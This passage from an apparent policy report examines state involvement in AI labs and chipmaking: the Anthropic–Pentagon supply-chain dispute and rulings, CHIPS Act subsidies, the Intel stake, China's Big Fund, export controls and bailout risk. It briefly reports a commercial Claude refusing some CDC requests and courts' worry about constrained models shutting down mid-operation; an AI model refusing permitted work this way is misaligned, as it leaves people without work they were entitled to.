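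These decisions can cost a lab far more than losing a contract would. If a three-month delay can cost Anthropic up to $5.4 billion in revenue, a 19-day delay could, at the same rate, cost it up to about $1.1 billion, more than five times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

A good argument for some review is that a government can look for dangers to the public that customers have little reason to test for. Axios reports the common objection that delays could reduce American labs' lead over Chinese ones.

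A formal licensing law would usually set out what a lab must prove, how long officials may take and how the lab can appeal. Outsiders can learn much less about the 2026 arrangement. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without published rules, it is hard to tell whether officials treat every lab alike.

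This secrecy would make a public stake riskier. Altman discussed giving the government shares with officials including Lutnick, who reportedly warned him about GPT-5.6. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI offered shares in return for permission, but the administration has linked permission to payment before. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD and Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences.

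### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a company can sell an AI model to the government and still refuse some uses of it. The judgment by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in detail how the dispute began.

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed them some uses that it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it. The Pentagon had seen no security risk in the limits, and had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

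In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law offered too little protection. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

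On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military could not do without it.

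Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence, and made the formal designation on 3 March. By then OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon. As with DeepSeek and its investors, the side with other offers had more bargaining power. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

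### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its favour on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misused the law.

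That law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a model after the Pentagon deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

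The Pentagon's behaviour weakened its case. The official who wrote the memorandum justifying the designation complained in it about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei about new contract terms and said the two sides were "very close". In April several agencies had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model or were preparing to.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon under the other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a security risk, and was unwilling to second-guess the defence secretary. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the court refused in April to suspend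 the exclusion, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war.

The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This fear has some basis, since in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But a shutdown could result only from the model's training, not from Anthropic's contract terms, and models from companies that accept every lawful use carry the same risk. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before they deploy it, which should catch some of these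 failures.

The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly train its moral views into a model before delivering it, whatever the contract allowed. Tests can't rule that out completely. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Accepting the government's argument would make a supplier's honesty central to any decision to buy an AI model. It would also let officials treat public disagreement as evidence that a company can't be trusted, which Lin considered unlawful.

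The Pentagon's supporters also argue that the military, rather than its suppliers, should decide how it uses what it buys. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company supplying an essential system while keeping control over its lawful military uses. That is a strong reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. But it doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

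Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters, but its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Its survival is only a partial guide to how another lab would fare, because Lin suspended the wider bans within a month. A smaller company with more government customers might have given in before a court could help it.

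The two rulings leave Anthropic with partial protection. Lin's judgment blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But the appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

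## Chip subsidies and publicly funded computing power

The US and Chinese governments have both put far more public money into making chips than into the labs that use them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry, about seven times what federal agencies committed under AI contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. China's state semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, has grown to 686.7 billion yuan over three phases, more than eleven times the size of the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

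The best labs can find private investors, but no lab could pay for a chip industry. Samsung alone expected to spend $37 billion on its factories in Texas. Governments also want chips for weapons, cars and phones, so they would probably support chip factories even if frontier labs didn't exist. The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), while Taiwan and South Korea gained much of the new capacity. China's government also worries that the United States can cut off its chip supply.

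### From a factory subsidy to a lab

A subsidy for a chip factory goes to the company at the start of a long supply chain that ends with an AI lab. The factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer, and another plant cuts up the wafer and packages the chips, which for AI means joining processors to fast memory. A manufacturer then builds the chips into servers, a cloud company installs the servers in a data centre, and the lab rents time on them.

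TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, announced in 2020 that it would build factories in the United States (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, and TSMC received its final award in November 2024, at about the time its first Arizona factory reached high-volume production. In October 2025 the factory was increasing production of wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Marquez 2025, *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*). By July 2026 it had made some of the first American GB300s, a newer Nvidia AI chip, but they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*).

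Those chips therefore came almost four years after the law, and they weren't yet ready to use. TSMC began early construction of its own Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The first factory also serves customers with no connection to AI labs. It is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026.

The subsidy for TSMC's Arizona factories lowers the company's building costs, but labs that rent chips made there shouldn't expect a discount, because Nvidia can still charge whatever its customers will pay. Labs benefit if the subsidy increases the total supply of chips, or if the American factories keep running when a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan.

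TSMC might have built some of this capacity anyway, since it announced its plans before the law existed. But chip companies were probably counting on help. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that they began hiring in June 2021 in anticipation of subsidies, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. Customer demand seems to matter more for TSMC's later expansion. In late 2025 it reportedly moved the opening of its second factory from 2028 to 2027, with an executive citing demand for AI. By July 2026 TSMC had committed $265 billion to the United States, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026). Its CHIPS award of up to $11.6 billion, including loans, is less than 5% of that.

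### How the CHIPS Act pays

The act gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. The remaining $2.7 billion went to smaller programmes for defence, training and international cooperation. Congress later reserved $3.5 billion of the factory money for Secure Enclave, a programme that supplies advanced chips to the military and intelligence agencies.

The US Commerce Department pays companies their grants in instalments as they finish milestones, such as completing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. Each milestone has an expected date, which a company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it loses the instalment. A company that doesn't finish the whole project by a final "clawback" date may have to return money it has already received.

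By April 2026, the US Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42%, of the $31.2 billion it had awarded under the CHIPS Act, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a GAO audit for Congress. Intel received $7.9 billion of this under special terms. Excluding Intel, the department had paid out about 22% of the money awarded, more than three and a half years after the act became law.

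Slow payment is partly deliberate, because it protects taxpayers if a company abandons a factory. The companies had met the due date for every milestone they had finished, although nine of the 125 unfinished ones were past their expected dates. Uncertainty about awards also delayed some factories. Commerce didn't announce its first final award until September 2024, after TSMC had already postponed its second Arizona factory and given doubt about the subsidy as one reason. TSMC had also blamed a shortage of skilled workers for problems at its first Arizona factory.

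A separate tax credit can be worth much more than a grant. The act let companies subtract 25% of what they spent on chip factories and equipment from their tax bills, and Congress raised this to 35% in 2025. A company that spends $20 billion on a qualifying factory can now claim $7 billion, up from $5 billion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that grants should cover 4% or less of a project, or at most $800 million for this factory.

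The credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026. The company has not said when the factory will start production.

The grants also required companies to invest in their workers and communities, and businesses controlled by countries such as China couldn't apply. For 27 of the first 40 projects, the company agreed to share profits above a set threshold with the government. Commerce wanted these agreements to discourage companies from forecasting low profits to get a larger grant, since a company that did so might have to pay some of it back. It did not expect to earn much from them. The Trump administration has since removed two of the profit-sharing agreements, along with requirements to provide childcare.

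It made larger changes to the research programme, cancelling awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion. GAO found that Commerce had no adequate plan to replace some of the activities that the law requires, including a national programme for advanced packaging. The United States cancelled or paused support for packaging research while Nvidia's Arizona-made chips were being flown to Taiwan because there was no US plant to package them. Commerce has funded some commercial packaging plants, but one of the main ones, Amkor's in Arizona, has been delayed from 2027 to 2028.

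### The federal stake in Intel

Intel won a CHIPS grant of $7.9 billion in November 2024, but by the following summer its factories were short of customers. It had postponed the opening of a new plant in Ohio from 2026 to 2030 and said it might cancel the project. In August 2025 President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Within three weeks, the government agreed to become the company's largest shareholder.

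Intel announced that the U.S. government acquired 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake. The government paid with $8.9 billion that Intel was already due to receive: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. The government can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to discourage such a sale.

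The government spent only the grant money it had already promised to get its Intel shares, so Trump was nearly right, in cash terms, when he said the United States had paid nothing for them. But it had promised the grants in exchange for factories. According to GAO, the new contract counted each Intel project as complete once Intel had spent the full amount of the award on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce declared all six projects complete at once, although the Ohio factory was years from opening. The government also gave up its right to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier grants or share in the profits.

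By 15 July 2026, the government's Intel shares were worth $44.6 billion, five times their original value. The paper gain of about $36 billion exceeds the total direct CHIPS grants that Commerce had awarded to 24 companies, but it doesn't show that the deal produced more chips. The government gave up a contract that tied payment to construction, and as a shareholder it now profits when the share price rises, whether Intel achieves that by building factories or by cutting costs.

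The stake is formally passive: the government has no board seat or right to inside information, and it must vote with Intel's directors on most matters. But in August 2026, Tan called Lutnick before announcing that Intel would sell $15 billion of new shares, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). Lutnick approved the sale. The money will help pay for the Ohio factory. The government's percentage stake will shrink because it didn't buy any of the new shares.

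Intel's board may have had little choice about the original deal. A Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to court documents described in Stan (2026), *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. According to its minutes, the board found the first terms unattractive, but it approved the deal two days later. An Intel shareholder is suing the directors for giving in to what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and secured the immediate release of the grants. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

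Commerce has since made shares a more regular part of its chip subsidies. The mining and magnet company USA Rare Earth gave it $277 million of shares for a $277 million grant. In July 2026, NIST (2026), the Commerce agency that runs the programme, announced research awards in exchange for a minority stake in each company. A grant exchanged for shares of equal value is closer to an investment than a subsidy, which makes the American programme look more like China's. OpenAI's offer of shares to the government would extend the practice from factories to AI labs.

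### China's Big Fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, bought shares in chip companies from the start. The finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank supplied most of its money. Wang gives the size of its three phases:

| Phase | Started | Yuan | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 138.7bn | $21.8bn |
| Second | 2019 | 204bn | $29bn |
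| Third | 2024 | 344bn | $47.5bn |

The third phase alone is nearly as large as the CHIPS Act, although its money must be used to buy shares, while most CHIPS money was given as grants. About a sixth of the third phase's money went to the National AI Industry Investment Fund, so a little of China's chip money has reached DeepSeek and Moonshot AI directly.

The first phase supported companies at several points in the supply chain, including SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker; the memory maker YMTC; and NAURA and Piotech, which make equipment and materials for chip factories. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that by 2025 Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market, about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of that market.

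SMIC and other Chinese factories still struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers. They can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the finest circuits, so they use older machines and print each layer in several passes. Every extra pass adds cost and another chance of a defect, so a factory can master the technology and still be unable to compete on price. For a hypothetical wafer that costs $10,000 to process and holds 60 chips, each working chip costs about $185 if 90% of them work, but about $556 if only 30% do.

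SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Chinese companies are also trying to replace foreign lithography machines. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese version of the older type. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet type, but it is probably years from commercial use.

YMTC's progress matters less to AI labs because the company mainly makes flash memory for storing data, while AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory.

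It is hard to tell how much of this progress the Big Fund caused. Chinese chips would have gained market share anyway once the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best products in China. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, has also spent heavily from its own revenue. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026) finds that high-end chips remain one of the main gaps in China's industrial policy after a decade of support.

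In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation into Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and it detained several other people connected with the fund that summer. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, found that corruption and short-term thinking were wider problems in Chinese state funds. They doubt that closer supervision will be enough, because the funds' design encourages political investment decisions. The Big Fund's third and largest phase came two years after the investigation.

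### What export controls change for a lab

The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC's factories and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China, and tightened the rules a year later.

A Chinese lab can respond by using weaker chips, renting computers abroad, buying smuggled chips or designing models that need less computing power. Chan thinks Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones through some mix of these and distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

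Chinese labs have put particular effort into efficiency. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The labs also store parameters less precisely so that a model can run on fewer chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 500 at 4 bits. Moonshot AI built one of its Kimi models to run at 4 bits from the start. American labs use these methods too, but they can more easily buy extra chips when efficiency isn't enough.

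Labs that switch to Chinese chips lose time as well as performance. Most AI developers write code for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and adapting it to other chips can be difficult. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model, and the release was delayed.

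Developers can change chips more easily for running a finished model than for training one, because running a model divides into many separate requests. In a training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results continually, and one unreliable part can hold up all the others. Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into a single system, which uses more electricity than comparable American equipment. It planned to make 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Their software is closer to Nvidia's, which should make switching easier.

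Official pressure to buy Chinese chips is a form of industrial policy that costs the government almost nothing. DiPippo and colleagues found that China's direct subsidies had levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as local budgets tightened, and that officials increasingly relied on mandates that made companies bear the cost. If a lab spends 100 million yuan on Chinese chips and gets computing power that would have cost 70 million from Nvidia, it has in effect given the chip industry a 30 million yuan subsidy. This extra spending may offset some of the state money the lab receives through other programmes.

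For the extra cost, the lab also gets a Chinese supplier that Washington can't cut off as easily. *China's evolving industrial policy for AI* (Chan, Smith and colleagues) describes this as a choice between better models now and protection from sanctions later. A start-up that may run out of money next year has good reason to choose better models now, while ByteDance can afford to do some of both.

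The controls may also strengthen the industry they were meant to hold back. Chan argues that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but made officials and companies much more serious about making their own chips. But the Big Fund predates the main controls by several years, and Wang links its later phases to excitement about AI after AlphaGo and ChatGPT. The controls had more effect on private labs, which had little reason to buy Chinese chips while Nvidia's were freely available.

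### Vouchers and cheap electricity

Some public support benefits Chinese labs much sooner than a factory subsidy does. For example, companies can use compute vouchers from their local government to pay part of their bill at an approved data centre.

Shanghai has set aside 600 million yuan ($84 million) for vouchers that cover up to 80% of a company's bill for renting computing power, according to OODA Loop's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. At the full 80%, a start-up would pay 400,000 yuan of a 2 million yuan bill, which could decide whether it can afford to train a model at all.

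Vouchers help large labs far less, because governments cap how much each company can claim. They are typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025). Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek is based, offers unusually generous support of up to 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), but even the maximum would make little difference to DeepSeek. A company there with a computing bill of 100 million yuan would get back no more than 8% of it. Shanghai's entire voucher budget would have paid for about two days of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

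Cheap electricity is more useful to companies that run large data centres. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Data centres with Nvidia chips did not qualify. If Chinese chips need 40% more electricity to do the same work, a company paying half price spends 30% less on power than it would using Nvidia chips at full price. This saving offsets part of what the company loses by buying less efficient chips.

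American Affairs contrasts China, which subsidises data centres and regulates models, with the United States, where many rules slow construction but the government has hesitated to regulate models. The CHIPS Act and the government's control over model releases in 2026 weaken the contrast, but it still holds for computing power. Federal money helps build chip factories, but American labs pay for their data centres with private money.

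### Empty data centres during a chip shortage

China's government planned to move computing to its western provinces, where electricity is cheaper, under a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Wang reports that local governments and companies proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Many of the centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at only 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have abandoned more than 100 projects. These usage rates describe the worst cases, not China's computing power as a whole.

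Over the same period, Chinese start-ups complained that they couldn't get enough chips. One reason is that a lab can't use spare chips in different places as one machine. If 40 data centres each have 500 unused chips, the country has 20,000 to spare, but a lab that needs 5,000 fast, closely connected chips for a training run won't find them in any one centre. The spare chips may also be old, or of several makes that don't work well together.

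Poorly built data centres are another problem for the national computing network, according to Chan's newsletter, High Capacity. Local officials need visible results before their next posting, and they can point to a finished data centre whether or not any lab wants to use it.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have the best chips, have become less willing to rent out their AI servers because they need them for their own models, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechPowerUp. A start-up may therefore depend on a competitor that is reluctant to rent it computing power.

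Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* describes computing vouchers and the planned national network as a way to fill China's empty data centres. Vouchers can help if those centres have suitable chips, since using an idle chip costs little more than the electricity. But if start-ups all need the same scarce chips, vouchers mostly let them bid against one another, and much of the subsidy goes to the data centres' owners through higher rents.

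The same difference will affect the reported plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on a national network of AI data centres. A network could send users' requests to whichever centre has room, so it should reduce waste in running finished models. It would help less with training unless the money also paid for large groups of modern chips in one place. Chinese factories can't yet make enough of those chips, and export controls limit how many China can import.

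## Who bears the loss when a company fails

The owner of an empty data centre can abandon it or pay for better chips to attract customers. The money already spent is gone either way, so the owner should compare only the extra cost with the extra income. This makes sense for a single project, but it can encourage bad projects if people learn to count on the extra money.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this expectation of rescue a soft budget constraint. He argued in 1979 and 1980 that firms in socialist economies paid little attention to profit because they knew the state would cover their losses. Most explanations of the problem were political, for example that governments feared unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a funder interested only in profit can face the same problem.

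### Why a funder pays twice

Suppose a good project costs 1 and returns 1.2 after a year. A poor project also costs 1, but after a year it is unfinished and needs 1 more to return 1.5. Founders know which kind they have, while the funder finds out only after spending the first sum.

| What the funder does with a poor project | Spent | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never funds it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
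| Stops after a year | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pays again | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

After the first year, paying again leaves the funder 0.5 better off than stopping, although the whole project loses 0.5. A funder that has the money will therefore pay again, so founders won't believe its threats to stop. In the model, founders benefit from finishing a project, through their pay or reputation, but are worse off if it stops early. Founders with poor projects apply only if they expect a rescue. If they are half of the applicants, the funder loses 0.15 per project on average.

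A funder with no money left for a second payment can refuse it more credibly. The founder then has to find a new funder, who can't see how well the first one supervised the project. Suppose the finished project pays either 4 or nothing, and supervision costing 1.5 gives it a 75% chance of success. The expected payoff after the cost of supervision is 75% of 4, minus 1.5, which is the 1.5 in the table.

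A new funder who expects a 75% chance of success will want 1.33 of the 4, to get its 1 back on average. The first funder then keeps only 2.67 if the project succeeds, so it has less reason to supervise. If the cost of supervision rises with the square of the chance of success, the first funder will supervise only enough to give a 50% chance. The new funder, foreseeing this, will want 2, which lowers the chance to 37.5%. It will then want 2.67, which lowers the chance to 25%, and at that point it would need the entire 4. The two can't agree, so the project stops, and founders who expect this don't bring poor projects to funders.

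A government that cares about jobs as well as returns will rescue a failing company more readily than a private funder will. Suppose the second payment of 1 returned only 0.8 but saved jobs the government valued at 0.3. A private funder would refuse, but the government would pay because it would count the total benefit as 1.1.

But strict funders can lose good projects. Suppose a capable founder could choose a slow project that costs 2 and returns 3, for a profit of 1, instead of a quick one with a profit of 0.2. After a year, the slow project looks like a poor one. Small funders that assume every unfinished project is poor will cut it off, so the founder chooses the quick one. A large funder would make money on ten slow projects if at least four returned 3 and the rest returned 1.5. Dewatripont and Maskin found that an economy can settle into either small funders and quick projects or large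 funders and slow ones.

"Large" here means having spare money, whoever owns it. Google is both a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, so it might have as good a reason as any government ministry to put in more money if Anthropic were failing.

### The OpenAI backstop dispute

In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the White House to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for the industry, including for suppliers of copper, aluminium and rare earths, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Soon afterwards its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen".

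Under a loan guarantee, the government repays the lender if the borrower can't. Suppose a $10 billion data-centre loan has a 4% chance each year of a default that costs the lender half its money. The lender would charge about $200 million a year in extra interest to cover that risk. With a free government guarantee, the borrower saves the $200 million, and taxpayers take on a risk that costs them the same amount on average. The government spends nothing at first, but it has promised to cover the lender's loss before anyone knows whether the project is a good one.

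Friar quickly withdrew the remark. She wrote in a post quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Sam Altman added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*. David Sacks, then at the White House, ruled out a federal bailout. In a post quoted by The Edge Singapore, he argued that the country had five or more leading model developers, so that if one failed, its rivals would fill the gap. Other officials also ruled out a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

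Altman still welcomed government help for a domestic supply chain, which he called "super different" from loan guarantees to OpenAI, PYMNTS reported. The two do differ, because a factory making electrical transformers could sell to other customers if OpenAI failed. But if the factory had expanded mainly to supply AI data centres, a fall in OpenAI's orders could leave the government repaying the factory loans it had guaranteed.

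In a letter to the White House published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it. She noted that the company had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it made. In her separate *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*, she asked under what circumstances the company would seek or accept government support. OpenAI's need for computing power is enough to explain its large contracts, but whatever the motive, those contracts could make a rescue more likely.

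Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares such support with federal aid to American railways in the nineteenth century. The government gave railway companies land and 30-year loans, and the companies also sold private bonds secured on the same assets. They kept the profits and overcharged towns that had only one line, until Congress created a regulator in 1887. Brookings concludes that any AI company with public support should have to offer access to its infrastructure on fair and equal terms. That would give the public something in return for its risk, but a company that expected a rescue could still overspend.

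Sacks's argument is strong if one lab fails because of its own mistakes. Its customers can switch to a competitor, and another company can buy its data centres. The government could also pay to finish a half-built data centre while letting the lab's shareholders lose everything, which would preserve most of the deterrent. His argument is much weaker if all the labs get into trouble at the same time, for example because customers spend less on AI than investors expected.

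### Debt that connects the companies

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. The bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

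The bank put the cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. In many off-balance-sheet deals, a separate company borrows money to build a data centre, and a cloud company promises to lease the building or guarantees part of the debt without recording the whole loan as its own. Private companies are already providing the sort of backstop that Friar suggested the government could offer. If a lab stopped paying its cloud supplier, the supplier would still owe rent on the data centre, and the lenders would depend on the supplier for repayment.

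The $4 trillion includes the ordinary debts of very profitable companies and is not a forecast of losses. In November the Bank of England found that swings in AI share prices had so far caused little trouble in other markets. But losses spread across banks, pension savers and bondholders would put more pressure on a government to step in than losses confined to one lab's shareholders. The bank also reports that rising government debts are reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks, which would make a rescue harder to afford.

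Some American campaigners want politicians to rule out a rescue now. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project asks Democrats to reject one under any circumstances, and Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare to resist the industry's demands. A public promise would make a rescue more embarrassing, but Congress could still change its mind in a crisis because, as the table above shows, a rescue can look like the cheaper choice once the money is gone.

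### When a Chinese local government stops paying

State investors supply most of the money in Chinese venture funds, but the state evidently doesn't rescue every company in a priority industry. Guidance funds spread the money among thousands of separate funds with limited budgets, and many of those can't invest again to save a failing company. Start-ups may therefore have harder budget constraints than the state's share of the funding would suggest. Wang reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years, though many were probably tiny, since by a broad definition China has had about 1.4 million AI firms.

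The chipmaker HSMC is the best-known large failure. It started in Wuhan in 2017, planning to spend 128 billion yuan on making advanced chips, and hired a former TSMC executive, Chiang Shang-yi, to run the company. The city's Dongxihu district held 10% through a state-owned company. The private majority owner had no record in chipmaking and did not supply the capital it had promised. In July 2020 the district warned that HSMC was short of money and might stall. The district took over the company that November but abandoned the unfinished factory, and in early 2021 HSMC told its remaining staff to leave.

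According to the district, HSMC had invested about 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019, some 12% of the planned total. Nearly nine-tenths of the cost remained, compared with half in the worked example when the funder decides whether to pay again. A rescue would therefore have required a very large new investment, and a city district has far less money than a national government.

The district's refusal came too late to prevent the waste. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the threat of being cut off deters founders only if they lose something when the project stops. HSMC's promoters had put in little of their own money, so they had little to lose by trying.

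Hangzhou's investment in 01.AI looks more like a rescue, since it came a month after the lab stopped offering its own models on its public platform. But 01.AI still had paying customers and might have survived without the money. The city also got a headquarters in return, so it didn't simply cover past losses.

Local-government investors can also demand their money back. Between the start of 2023 and September 2024, Shenzhen Capital Group, a large venture investor backed by the local government, issued at least 41 notices seeking legal help, 35 of them about share buybacks, according to Caixin's *China’s PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024). One start-up had promised to list on a stock exchange by the end of 2023. When it missed the deadline, it had to buy back half of the group's 2018 stake but managed only part of the payment. The notices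 involved only a small minority of the 1,825 projects the group had invested in.

### Why a founder can owe the investors money

Shenzhen Capital Group was relying on redemption clauses, which give investors these buyback rights. Wang reports that they appear in more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals and make the founder personally liable about two-thirds of the time. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, puts the share at over 90% of deals.

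The investor typically claims the original sum plus 8% to 15% interest a year, according to ECGI's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals*. On an investment of 20 million yuan, the claim would be between 29 million and 40 million yuan after five years.

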